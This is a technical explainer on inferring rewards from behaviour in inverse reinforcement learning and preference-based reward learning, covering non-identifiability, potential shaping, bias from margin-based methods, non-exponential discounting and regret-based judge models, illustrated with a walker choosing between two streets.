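# Inferring Rewards from Behaviour When Different Behaviours Earn the Same Total Reward

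## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent might be a taxi driver, a mouse in a maze or a visitor to a website. The observer represents the agent's wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice.

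The difficulty arises even in simple cases. A person can walk to a shop by two equally good routes and takes the left one every day. They may like the left-hand street better, or they may have no preference and simply have fallen into a habit years ago. An observer who sees only the walks cannot tell which.

The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose the council puts a small toll on the left-hand street. Someone with no preference has good reason to cross to the right, while someone who really likes the left will pay. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, want to recover the agent's actual reward, not just one that fits its behaviour, because only the actual reward supports valid predictions in a changed environment. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example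 from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. Past sales therefore provide little direct evidence of what a cut would do, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car buyers want and computed how they would behave under taxes they had never faced. If two sets of preferences fit the old sales equally well, the forecast can depend on which one the economist picked.

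### States, actions and returns

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. The walk to the shop needs four states: home, the left-hand street, the right-hand street and the shop. At home the walker has two actions, turning left and turning right. On either street the only action is to walk on. A transition model gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. Here, turning left leads to the left-hand street with probability 1. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. This walker's policy is to turn left at home with probability 1.

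Now for some rewards. Setting out along either street costs 1, for the effort. Walking on into the shop earns 10, and the trip is over. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The return is the total reward along a course of behaviour after this discounting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 the left route returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and so does the right. That is a tie: two available behaviours with equal return under the reward in question. (Where chance plays a part, the agent compares expected returns, averaged over what might happen.)

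### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy with a high return. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. Cao and colleagues trace the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller. They also credit Russell with remarking in 1998 that the general problem is ill-posed.

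Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found it uncomfortably large. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every action in every state earns the same reward c, then in a process that never ends, with discount factor γ, every policy returns c/(1 − γ). Every policy is therefore optimal, including the one the observer saw, so the observed behaviour is always consistent with an agent that has no preferences.

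Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward remains consistent with the results of any sequence of experiments on an optimal agent. They also make a point that applies directly to the shop, which is that an indifferent agent may behave exactly like an agent with real preferences. A method guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore misjudge some agent that is not indifferent.

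Ng and Russell's remedy was a set of heuristics for choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. If someone turns left every day, such a rule favours a strong liking for the left. This gives a definite answer, but it excludes indifference by convention, since there is no evidence against it in the walks.

### From returns to choice probabilities

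Rewards are hard to infer from strictly optimal behaviour. If the left route returned 8.01 and the right 8, a strictly optimal walker would turn left every day, just as they would if the gap were 5. If the returns were equal, optimality would not determine how often the walker took each route. People also do different things in what looks like the same situation, and a model of perfect optimisation cannot account for that.

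The usual repair is to assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. It chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's reward times a rationality coefficient β:

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b)), with the sum running over all available options b.

When choices have later consequences, r(a) gives way to the expected return from taking a and carrying on from there. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β grows, its choices approach the strict optimum. (The notation is a nuisance here: Rawat and Rust keep β for the discount factor and write σ for what is here 1/β, while Cao and colleagues call it λ.)

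For two options the formula simplifies to

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [G(left) − G(right)])).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two returns are equal. With β = 1, a gap of 1 in favour of the left produces left turns on 73 per cent of days, a gap of 2 on 88 per cent, and a gap of 5 on 99.3 per cent. The logarithm of the odds of turning left equals β times the gap, so an observer can infer the difference in return from the frequency of left turns. The same curve is the standard model of a person who compares two behaviours, such as two clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The returns are then those of the behaviours being compared, and β measures how reliably the person picks the one with the higher return.

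The formula is compatible with several explanations of the randomness in the walker's choices. Economists assume that the walker optimises every morning, but with private reasons that the observer never sees, such as a sore heel or a letter to post. If the effects of those reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly this formula. Much of the IRL literature instead gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. Rawat and Rust show that these two accounts yield identical choice probabilities. Other work treats departures from the optimum as mistakes. An observer cannot tell from choice frequencies alone whether the walker is making mistakes or acting on unseen reasons.

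In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred a reward from GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were 900,000 moves between them. Their model gave each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so equally rewarding routes were equally likely. On trips not used to fit the model, the predicted routes matched the drivers' own for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model in which everyone takes the fastest route.

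That prediction is useful, but it doesn't recover what the drivers wanted. The method matches average features of the routes, such as miles of motorway and numbers of left turns. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, matching them earns as much reward as the drivers earned, whatever the weights are. Imitating the drivers therefore doesn't require knowing the right weights, but predicting how they would respond to a new toll does.

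### Three ways to get stuck

It is easy to run together three quite different problems here.

Different behaviours can earn the same total reward. When each street subtracts 1 from the reward, always going left, always going right and tossing a coin to choose all earn a total of 8, so even an observer who knew the reward exactly could not predict the route. If we assume only that the walker is optimal, seeing them go left every day is not evidence against the tie. If we assume the walker is Boltzmann-rational, it is very strong evidence against the tie, because such a walker would choose equally rewarding routes equally often.

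Different rewards can predict the same behaviour. For example, always turning left is optimal whether turning right earns 1, 2 or 50 less. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational, we can also infer the size of this gap from the share of left turns, but nothing more. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the ambiguity to the fact that choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' values. Adding 3 to the reward for turning either way therefore doesn't change the walks. Potential shaping, a change to the rewards whose effects cancel along every path, can't be detected from behaviour either.

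Two different pairs of belief and reward can predict the same behaviour. Suppose one walker does not dislike the right-hand street but believes that roadworks close it half the time and send people home without their shopping. The expected return for turning right is then −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. A second walker knows that the street is always open but dislikes it, and gets a reward of −5.5 for setting out along it. The return for turning right is then −5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 3.5. Both walkers compare this with a return of 8 for turning left, so at any given β they turn left equally often.

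Rawat and Rust ask whether one can work backwards from an agent's policy to the reward, the transition model the agent believes in and the discount factor that together produced it. This is impossible without further restrictions. Econometricians often add one by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Since the right-hand street is in fact always open, an observer who assumed this would attribute both walkers' left turns to dislike, and would be wrong about the first walker.

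### Non-identifiability and bias

Cao and colleagues split the inference into two steps. The observer first estimates the policy by counting how often the walker turns left when leaving home. The fraction of left turns approaches the true probability as the days go by. The observer then infers the reward from the policy, and this second step gets no easier however long the observer watches.

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would recover it, either exactly or up to differences that one can specify. Otherwise it is non-identifiable, and the data can only narrow it down to a feasible set, which contains all the reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well under the assumed behaviour model. A behaviour model is the rule by which a reward is supposed to produce behaviour. For Boltzmann-rational agents, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026)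 states that rewards stay ambiguous up to shaping "regardless of how rich the data is".

The words "of the given kind" matter in that definition. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first is about units, such as dollars or cents, and is harmless, though no experiment on an optimal agent can remove it. The second can be removed by observing the agent in a different environment. A toll on the left-hand street for a day would create a different environment, while a thousand more ordinary days would only add observations from the same one.

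Bias is an error with a direction. Where non-identifiability leaves the observer with too many answers, bias leaves one that is off to a particular side, and it stays off however long the record grows. (Sampling noise, the luck of a short record, is neither of these, and more days do cure it.)

The walker with the habit shows how trying to resolve the ambiguity can introduce a bias. Suppose the two streets really are tied in reward. An observer who assumes only that the walker is optimal gets a feasible set that is vague but correct, since it includes the tie. Another observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 and sees a hundred left turns in a row. Under a tie, that record has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so the observer rejects the tie. A gap of 5 in favour of the left street gives the record a probability of about one half, and larger gaps always fit better. The extra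 assumption makes the answer more precise but false, and another hundred mornings of left turns would make the observer more confident in it.

Calling an error like this an "underestimate" can only mean that a reward is too low relative to something else. It cannot mean that all the estimated rewards are too low, because Amin and Singh prove that adding the same amount to every reward leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged in every standard endless environment, and Cao and colleagues note the same for Boltzmann-rational agents. A reward can be too low relative to something else in two ways.

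Undervaluation means inferring too low a reward for one option relative to another. The observer who assumed β = 1 undervalues the right-hand street by 5 or more, when the two streets actually have equal reward.

Shrinkage occurs when the inferred differences between rewards are smaller than the true ones. A walker whose true β is 1 and whose true reward gap is 2 in favour of the left street turns left on 88 per cent of days, which gives log-odds of 2. An observer who wrongly assumes that β is 2 divides the log-odds by 2 and infers a gap of 1. The observer ranks the streets correctly but halves the strength of the preference. The estimated gap always equals the true gap times the true β divided by the assumed β, so overrating someone's reliability shrinks their inferred preferences and underrating it stretches them. A toll on the left street worth 1.5 in the same units would reveal the error,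 because the observer would expect the walker to turn right on most days, but the walker would still usually turn left.

Shrinkage and undervaluation are overlapping but distinct errors. Between two options, shrinkage always undervalues the better one relative to the worse. But undervaluing an option makes the estimated gap too large if that option was already the worse one or the two were tied. Correcting undervaluation therefore means raising the estimate for one option, whereas shrinkage requires spreading all the estimates further apart.

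## Listing the rewards that fit the behaviour equally well

An observer can begin by writing down every reward function that would have produced the walks. What goes on the list depends on the behaviour model. The oldest approach assumes a strictly optimal walker, and then a left turn every morning puts just one condition on the reward. Turning left must return at least as much as turning right:

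r(home, left) + 0.9 r(left street, walk on) ≥ r(home, right) + 0.9 r(right street, walk on).

The reward function consists of four numbers, and the feasible set contains every choice of those numbers that satisfies this inequality. All of them explain the walks perfectly. For example, a reward of −1 for setting out and 10 for reaching the shop, the same on both streets, satisfies the inequality with 8 on each side. Four zeros also satisfy it, as does a reward of a million for turning left and zero for everything else.

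Longer problems need one more ingredient, because an action may lead to further choices. Let v(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent carries on as observed, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a first and then carrying on as observed:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′) | s, a],

where E averages over the possible next states s′. If a* is the action that the observer saw in state s, the agent is optimal exactly when Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every other action a, in every state. It is enough to check one departure at a time. If no single departure from the observed policy raises the return, no combination of departures does either.

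Ng and Russell gave these inequalities for rewards that depend only on the state, and Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive them in a few lines. Write r for the list of state rewards, P* for the table of transition probabilities under the observed actions, and Pₐ for the same table under some other action a. The values satisfy v = r + γP*v, which solves to v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The immediate reward is now the same whatever the agent does, so only the next states matter, and optimality requires P*v ≥ Pₐv. Substituting for v gives

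(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The observer knows every coefficient of r, so the constraints are linear in the unknown rewards, and a standard linear program can search the set of feasible rewards quickly. Linearity also means that doubling a feasible reward, or adding two together, gives another feasible reward, so the set is a cone whose tip is the reward that is zero everywhere. The set is also very large. In a variant of an example from Cao and colleagues, the agent receives any fixed positive reward for doing what it did and zero for doing anything else, which makes its policy optimal.

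### Revealed and hidden ties

Each of these conditions is a "greater than or equal to" inequality, so it allows ties. If an optimal agent mixes between two actions, both must earn the same return. Suppose the walker turns left on 99 days and right on one. If they acted optimally on all hundred days, turning right must have been optimal too, so the inequality holds in both directions and the two returns are equal.

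If the observer assumes strict optimality, a single absent-minded right turn in a hundred days is enough to make them infer a tie instead of a clear preference for the left. An observer who assumed a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 would infer from the same hundred days that going left earns log 99, or about 4.6, more reward than going right.

Fitting a single reward can fail when a record contains many conflicting moves. Zhu and colleagues consider animals in experiments, which often pursue one subgoal after another. They use the example of a snake on a 48-by-48 grid, chasing a reward that jumps to a random square whenever the snake reaches it. The snake's moves conflict over the whole record, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a single reward fitted to such a record is likely to be zero everywhere. They instead cut the record at each jump and fit a separate reward to each piece, which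 works in this example because they supply the places to cut.

A tie can also stay hidden, because the walker may turn left every day even if turning right is just as good. Knowing how the walker chooses among equally good options would help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider an agent that takes every optimal action with some positive probability. If such an agent never turns right, turning right must be worse.

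Skalse and Abate (2024) prove, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that if an agent chooses among optimal actions by any rule other than sampling all of them, even a complete record of its policy leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine which policies are optimal. But sampling all the optimal actions is a poor description of how people behave. Someone who settled on the left-hand street years ago and hasn't thought about it since is not sampling the other optimal routes.

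If the walker prefers the left street but the observer infers a reward that makes the streets tie, a robot built to run the errand might take the worse street. If the observer infers a preference when the streets actually tie, the observer will mispredict how the walker responds to a small toll.

### Why wide margins turn ties into preferences

Ng and Russell's way of choosing from the feasible set leads to the second mistake. Their linear program, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, looks for the reward that maximises the gap between the best action and the next best, summed over all states. It also prefers small rewards. In symbols, it maximises

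Σₛ [Q(s, a*) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |r|,

where the maximum runs over the actions that the agent didn't take and λ sets the penalty on large rewards. A cap on the size of each reward keeps the answer finite.

To see what this does to a tie, fix the reward for reaching the shop at 10 and let the program choose only the two rewards for setting out, anywhere between −10 and 10. It then maximises

r(left) − r(right) − λ(|r(left)| + |r(right)|).

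Each unit added to r(left) or taken off r(right) adds 1 to the objective and subtracts a penalty of λ. If λ is below 1, the best rewards are 10 for the left and −10 for the right, a gap of 20. If λ is above 1, both rewards are zero. The same walks can therefore produce either the strongest preference that the cap allows or no preference, depending on the λ that the observer picked.

Zhu and colleagues show that such a critical penalty exists in general, and they recommend a λ just below it. For the walker, that still gives a gap of 20, so if the streets really tie, the observer has undervalued the right-hand street by 20. More data won't correct this, because another year of left turns leaves the program unchanged. When two options tie and the agent always takes the same one, a wide-margin method predictably undervalues the other.

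Later versions soften this. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives one in which the observed action should beat each alternative by a margin of 1, with some slack where it can't. Widening the gap from there to the cap doesn't improve the program's objective, so the error is likely to be smaller. But a tie falls short of the margin by 1, so it still counts as a flaw in the explanation.

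Wide margins can still be useful. On a 16-by-16 grid where 10 per cent of moves went astray, Zhu and colleagues recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would be a perfect match up to scale, and a random reward would score about 0). The best action under the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94 per cent of squares. The test favours the method in one respect, because the method assumes large rewards in few places, which suits many grid problems. But the matching score can understate the method's performance, because it counts an equally good alternative as an error, so it can't show how well the method handles ties.

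### The feasible set for a Boltzmann-rational agent

A Boltzmann-rational walker's choice frequencies show which options are tied and how much the others differ in value, so the inequalities become equations. This makes the feasible set much smaller, but it still contains infinitely many rewards.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) now be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then continuing in the usual noisy way:

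Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing. In the model that Cao and colleagues use, it is a "soft" maximum over the options:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

With β = 1 and two options worth 8 each, V is about 8.7. The walker gains the extra 0.7 from being able to act on that morning's private reasons.

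The probability of choosing a is exp(β Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions, and that sum equals exp(β V(s)). Taking logarithms gives

(1/β) log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Now substitute the definition of Q and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

If β is known, the observer can estimate the first term on the right by counting. But the walks contain no direct information about V. Every reward that fits has this form for some V, and Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of V gives a reward that fits.

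Conversely, suppose we choose any number v(s) for each state, build a reward from the formula, and calculate Q using v as the value of the next state. The terms with γ cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = v(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). The soft maximum of Q over actions is v(s), because the action probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation for the value function, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. An agent with this reward therefore behaves exactly as observed.

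Now take any two rewards that fit and subtract one from the other. The log-probabilities cancel, leaving

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a],

where Φ, the potential, is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping. Behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and no further.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown, one per state. On the way to the shop there are four rewards and one observed frequency, the share of left turns. Three numbers remain free: the potentials of home and the two streets. (The trip ends at the shop, so its potential is zero.)

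*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces the theorem to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity is the same if the agent applies the Boltzmann formula to ordinary optimal returns instead of soft ones. All these results assume finitely many actions, and most also assume finitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem to very general spaces of states and actions, such as positions and speeds, for tasks of fixed length. In this version, rewards can also change in situations that the agent has zero probability of meeting.

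### Two rewards and a diversion

A neighbour of the walker finds the right-hand street easier. The neighbour's reward, A, is −1 for setting out on the left, 0 for setting out on the right, and 10 for reaching a shop by either street. With γ = 0.9, the left route returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the right returns 9. At β = 1, the neighbour turns left on 27 per cent of days.

Suppose the left-hand street has a potential of −5 and every other state has a potential of zero. The formula adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for stepping into the street and subtracts 5 from the reward for stepping out. The step out comes one step later, so its 5 is discounted to 4.5 and the two changes cancel: 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The resulting reward, reward B, describes someone who especially enjoys turning left out of the gate but gets less from the shop after walking up that street. This person also turns left on 27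 per cent of days, and no number of ordinary days will be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

Then the council digs up the left-hand street, and a diversion sends anyone who turns left on to the right-hand street instead.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left at home | −1 | 3.5 |
| Walking on from the left-hand street | 10 | 5 |
| Turning right at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walking on from the right-hand street | 10 | 10 |
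| Return for turning left, before the diversion | 8 | 8 |
| Return for turning left, after the diversion | 8 | 12.5 |
| Return for turning right, before and after | 9 | 9 |

Turning right is still best under reward A, but under reward B turning left is now better by 3.5, because the neighbour gets the bonus for turning left and never reaches the place where the penalty applied. The predicted share of left turns stays at 27 per cent under A and rises to 97 per cent under B.

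Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose it falls to 0.5 and there is no diversion. Turning right then returns 5. Turning left returns 4 under reward A and 6 under reward B, so the two rewards again favour different streets.

Reward B gives the extra 4.5 for turning left, wherever that leads. It could instead have given it for arriving on the left-hand street. After the diversion nobody arrives there, so the bonus would vanish and turning left would return 8, as under reward A. Skalse and colleagues note that shaping written in this second way, with the reward depending on where the agent ends up, preserves the optimal policies whatever the transitions, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The danger comes from not knowing whether the 4.5 is for the turn or the arrival, because before the diversion every left turn led to the left-hand street.

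Skalse and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, called S′-redistribution, which arises when rewards can depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. Suppose someone takes a bus that is late half the time. A reward of 10 when the bus is on time and 0 when it is late gives an expected reward of 5, and so does the reverse. If the service improves until nine buses in ten are on time, the expected reward becomes 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. They prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, the expected reward of an action could be any number.

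Economists often deal with the free potentials by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Kang's example is Rust's study of bus maintenance, where the analyst fixes the cost of replacing the engine. The remaining rewards then follow from the choice probabilities. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, and that is right as far as fitting the behaviour goes. But in the neighbour's case, setting the reward for walking on from the left-hand street at 10 selects reward A, and setting it at 5 selects reward B. If the figure is a convention and not a known cost, the forecast for the diversion depends on that convention.

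### When the ambiguity matters

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. Skalse and colleagues say that a use tolerates an ambiguity if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. An observer who only wants to predict the neighbour's walks in the present streets can use either A or B.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, this tolerance extends beyond copying. Potential shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount, so all the feasible rewards rank all the policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is unproblematic as long as the transitions and discount factor stay as they were and the agent really is Boltzmann-rational. (What happens when the behaviour model is wrong is a separate problem.)

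An observer learns less from an optimal agent. Even if the agent uses every optimal action, its behaviour shows only which actions are best, and almost never how the others rank. If there were a third street, an observer who had seen only left turns couldn't tell which of the other two was next best. This matters to anyone whose planning software might miss the best policy and return a worse one.

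The guarantees no longer hold once the transitions change. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to a maximum of 1. When rewards can depend on outcomes, any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, gives every feasible set a spread of 1 in the new environment. Any change in the discount factor has the same effect, except where actions don't affect what happens next.

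A tiny change in the environment can have a large effect on the average reward. In the bus example, a reward of 1,005 for a punctual bus and −995 for a late one also averages 5 when half the buses are late. If 51 per cent become punctual, the average jumps to 25, while under the original reward it rises only to 5.1. The worst cases need enormous rewards that happen to cancel in the old environment, and an observer with any sense of how much a punctual bus is worth can rule them out. Similarly, in the neighbour example, a potential changes the best route under the diversion only if it is below about −1.1, so an observer who knew that the bonus for turning left was small could still forecast correctly. The theorems show that behaviour alone does not protect against bad forecasts. Protection has to come from what the observer knows or assumes about the size and form of the reward, or from choices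 made in a second, sufficiently different environment.

This is a problem for the usual argument for inferring rewards. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That may well describe the true reward function. But the one an observer picks from a feasible set is reliable in the environment where the behaviour was observed, where the observer could simply have copied it, and may fail in new environments, where a transferable definition is supposed to help.

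### Ranking the sources of data

Some kinds of data narrow down the reward less than others, and Skalse and colleagues rank them by ambiguity. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that the first cannot distinguish are also indistinguishable using the second. The ranking assumes unlimited data, so it gives an upper limit on what any algorithm could learn.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
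|---|---|
| A Boltzmann-rational judge's comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for moves that cannot happen |
| The same judge's comparisons of whole courses of behaviour | Rewards for moves that the agent can never reach, and shaping that gives all starting states the same potential |
| A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy | Any potential shaping, and redistribution between outcomes |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Everything except which actions are optimal |

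The ordering is only partial. For example, knowing the expected return of every action in every state leaves different aspects of the reward undetermined than knowing the return of every complete course of behaviour, and neither is better overall. Skalse and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because combining two such sources always leaves less undetermined than either alone.

A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. A perfect judge who ranks three prizes reveals only their order, not how far apart they are in value. The prizes might be worth 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 30, and we need to know the distances to decide whether a coin toss between the first and the third is better than getting the second for certain. A Boltzmann-rational judge confuses close prizes more often than distant ones, so the error rate reveals the distance. Skalse and colleagues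 find that error-free comparisons of segments are not always enough to work out the best policy, because they lack this information about distance.

This advantage depends entirely on the errors following the Boltzmann formula. Skalse and colleagues warn that a source may look less ambiguous because it rests on less realistic assumptions. The top row of the table shows what could be learned from a judge whose errors follow the formula, and a real judge's errors may not.

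### Agents that do not discount exponentially

So far we have assumed that each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, which can make people change their minds.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, rewards now, one step away and two steps away are weighted 1, 1/2 and 1/3. From home, the full plan returns −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so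 the rest of the plan returns −16 + 15 = −1 and going home looks better. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals.

"Optimal" therefore has more than one meaning. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent does not foresee that it will change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate build a Boltzmann-rational version of each agent and show that the behaviour of the naive and sophisticated versions determines the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping.

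A problem arises when the observer uses the reward to give advice and judges the options with a constant discount factor. Suppose a person with k = 1 gains 2.5 on entering some state and loses 5 on leaving it one step later. On entering, this person discounts the later loss to 2.5, so the two cancel and do not affect behaviour. To an adviser who uses γ = 0.9, they are worth 2.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −2, which may be enough to change the advice.

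Skalse and Abate prove that this is nearly unavoidable. In almost any environment where every task eventually ends, and for any true reward, some other reward produces exactly the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under the steady discount factor γ, unless γ matches the person's own discount for the first step of delay. Even with that γ, the problem occurs in some environments unless the person discounts exponentially over the whole task. The result holds even when the observer knows exactly how the person discounts, and it doesn't depend on a diversion or a change of timetable.

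An adviser could avoid the mismatch by discounting the way the person does, but would then have to choose between the person's conflicting preferences. In the gym example, the person wants to exercise while at home but wants to leave once at the gym, so even an adviser who knew every reward exactly would face this choice.

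## Comparing behaviours whose rewards add up to the same total

An observer can learn a reward by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better, instead of watching them act. This method is common for robots and chatbots. Each clip is called a segment, meaning a run of consecutive steps, and the person who compares them is called the judge.

The usual model, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that the judge compares segments only by their partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the segment, ignoring those before and after it. The judge's choices follow the same logistic curve as the walker's, with β = 1 and the difference in partial return as the gap. The observer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. When two segments have equal totals, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen.

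*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where that prediction looks wrong. An agent has to reach a goal on a grid and receives a reward of −1 for every step. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both segments total −2, but most people would surely pick the first.

### Regret

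Knox and colleagues propose that judges respond to regret, which is how much return a segment gives up compared with acting optimally. Let V*(s) be the best expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Then

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], with the sum running over the steps of segment σ.

If chance plays no part and there is no discounting, the values of the states in between cancel, leaving

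regret(σ) = V*(start) − [R(σ) + V*(end)], where R(σ) is the partial return.

Suppose both segments start five steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −5. The first ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If we replace partial return with negative regret in the logistic curve, the judge has a 98 per cent chance of picking the first segment.

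The two models' predictions differ here because the clips end before the task does. If two clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing in the task is random, the models make the same prediction. The two routes to the shop are therefore tied under both models when the clips show the whole trip.

A clip can also stop just before something terrible happens. In one example from Knox and colleagues, a car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends. In another clip, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has lost nothing yet, but the second has the lower regret.

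When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret under the first formula doesn't depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has the same regret as buying one that loses, because the decision was the same. Judges who go by partial return prefer the winning ticket, and may prefer buying it to keeping the money, which is the wiser choice.

### What the choices identify

Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret identify the optimal policies. Suppose the observer sees unlimited choices between all pairs of segments of some fixed length. The judge picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and picks evenly when the regrets are equal, so the choices rank all the segments. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments are exactly the optimal ones. The actions in these segments are the optimal actions in each state, which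 determine the optimal policies. Any reward that reproduces the choices ranks the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof holds even if the judge never makes a mistake and the observer doesn't know the discount factor.

The optimal policies don't fully determine the reward, though. Potential shaping changes V* and Q* by the same amount in any given state, so it leaves every regret unchanged. Neighbours with rewards A and B would make the same comparisons, and the observer still couldn't predict what they would do when the council digs up the street.

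Partial return can do better than this in theory. In the ranking by Skalse and colleagues, a judge who compares segments by partial return leaves less ambiguity than any other source of data. But this result assumes that the judge's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, that the judge compares segments of any length, and that the discount factor is known. Knox and colleagues show that, without these conditions, partial return may fail to identify even the optimal policies.

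As with the three prizes earlier, a judge who never makes mistakes reveals only how they rank the outcomes. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to win or lose, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is better than the safe one. If a win is worth 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and is worse. A judge who compares single outcomes by partial return ranks a win above the safe outcome and a loss below it in both cases, so the judge's choices can't show which action is optimal.

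| | Win worth 11 | Win worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ranking by partial return | win, safe, loss | win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | win and loss tied, then safe | safe, then win and loss tied |

Boltzmann mistakes would solve the problem in principle, but at β = 1 the judge would pick the safe action over a win only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win were worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were worth 9. The observer would need thousands of comparisons to tell the two values apart. A judge who went by regret would pick the risky action 62 per cent of the time if the win were worth 11 and 38 per cent if it were worth 9, so a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough.

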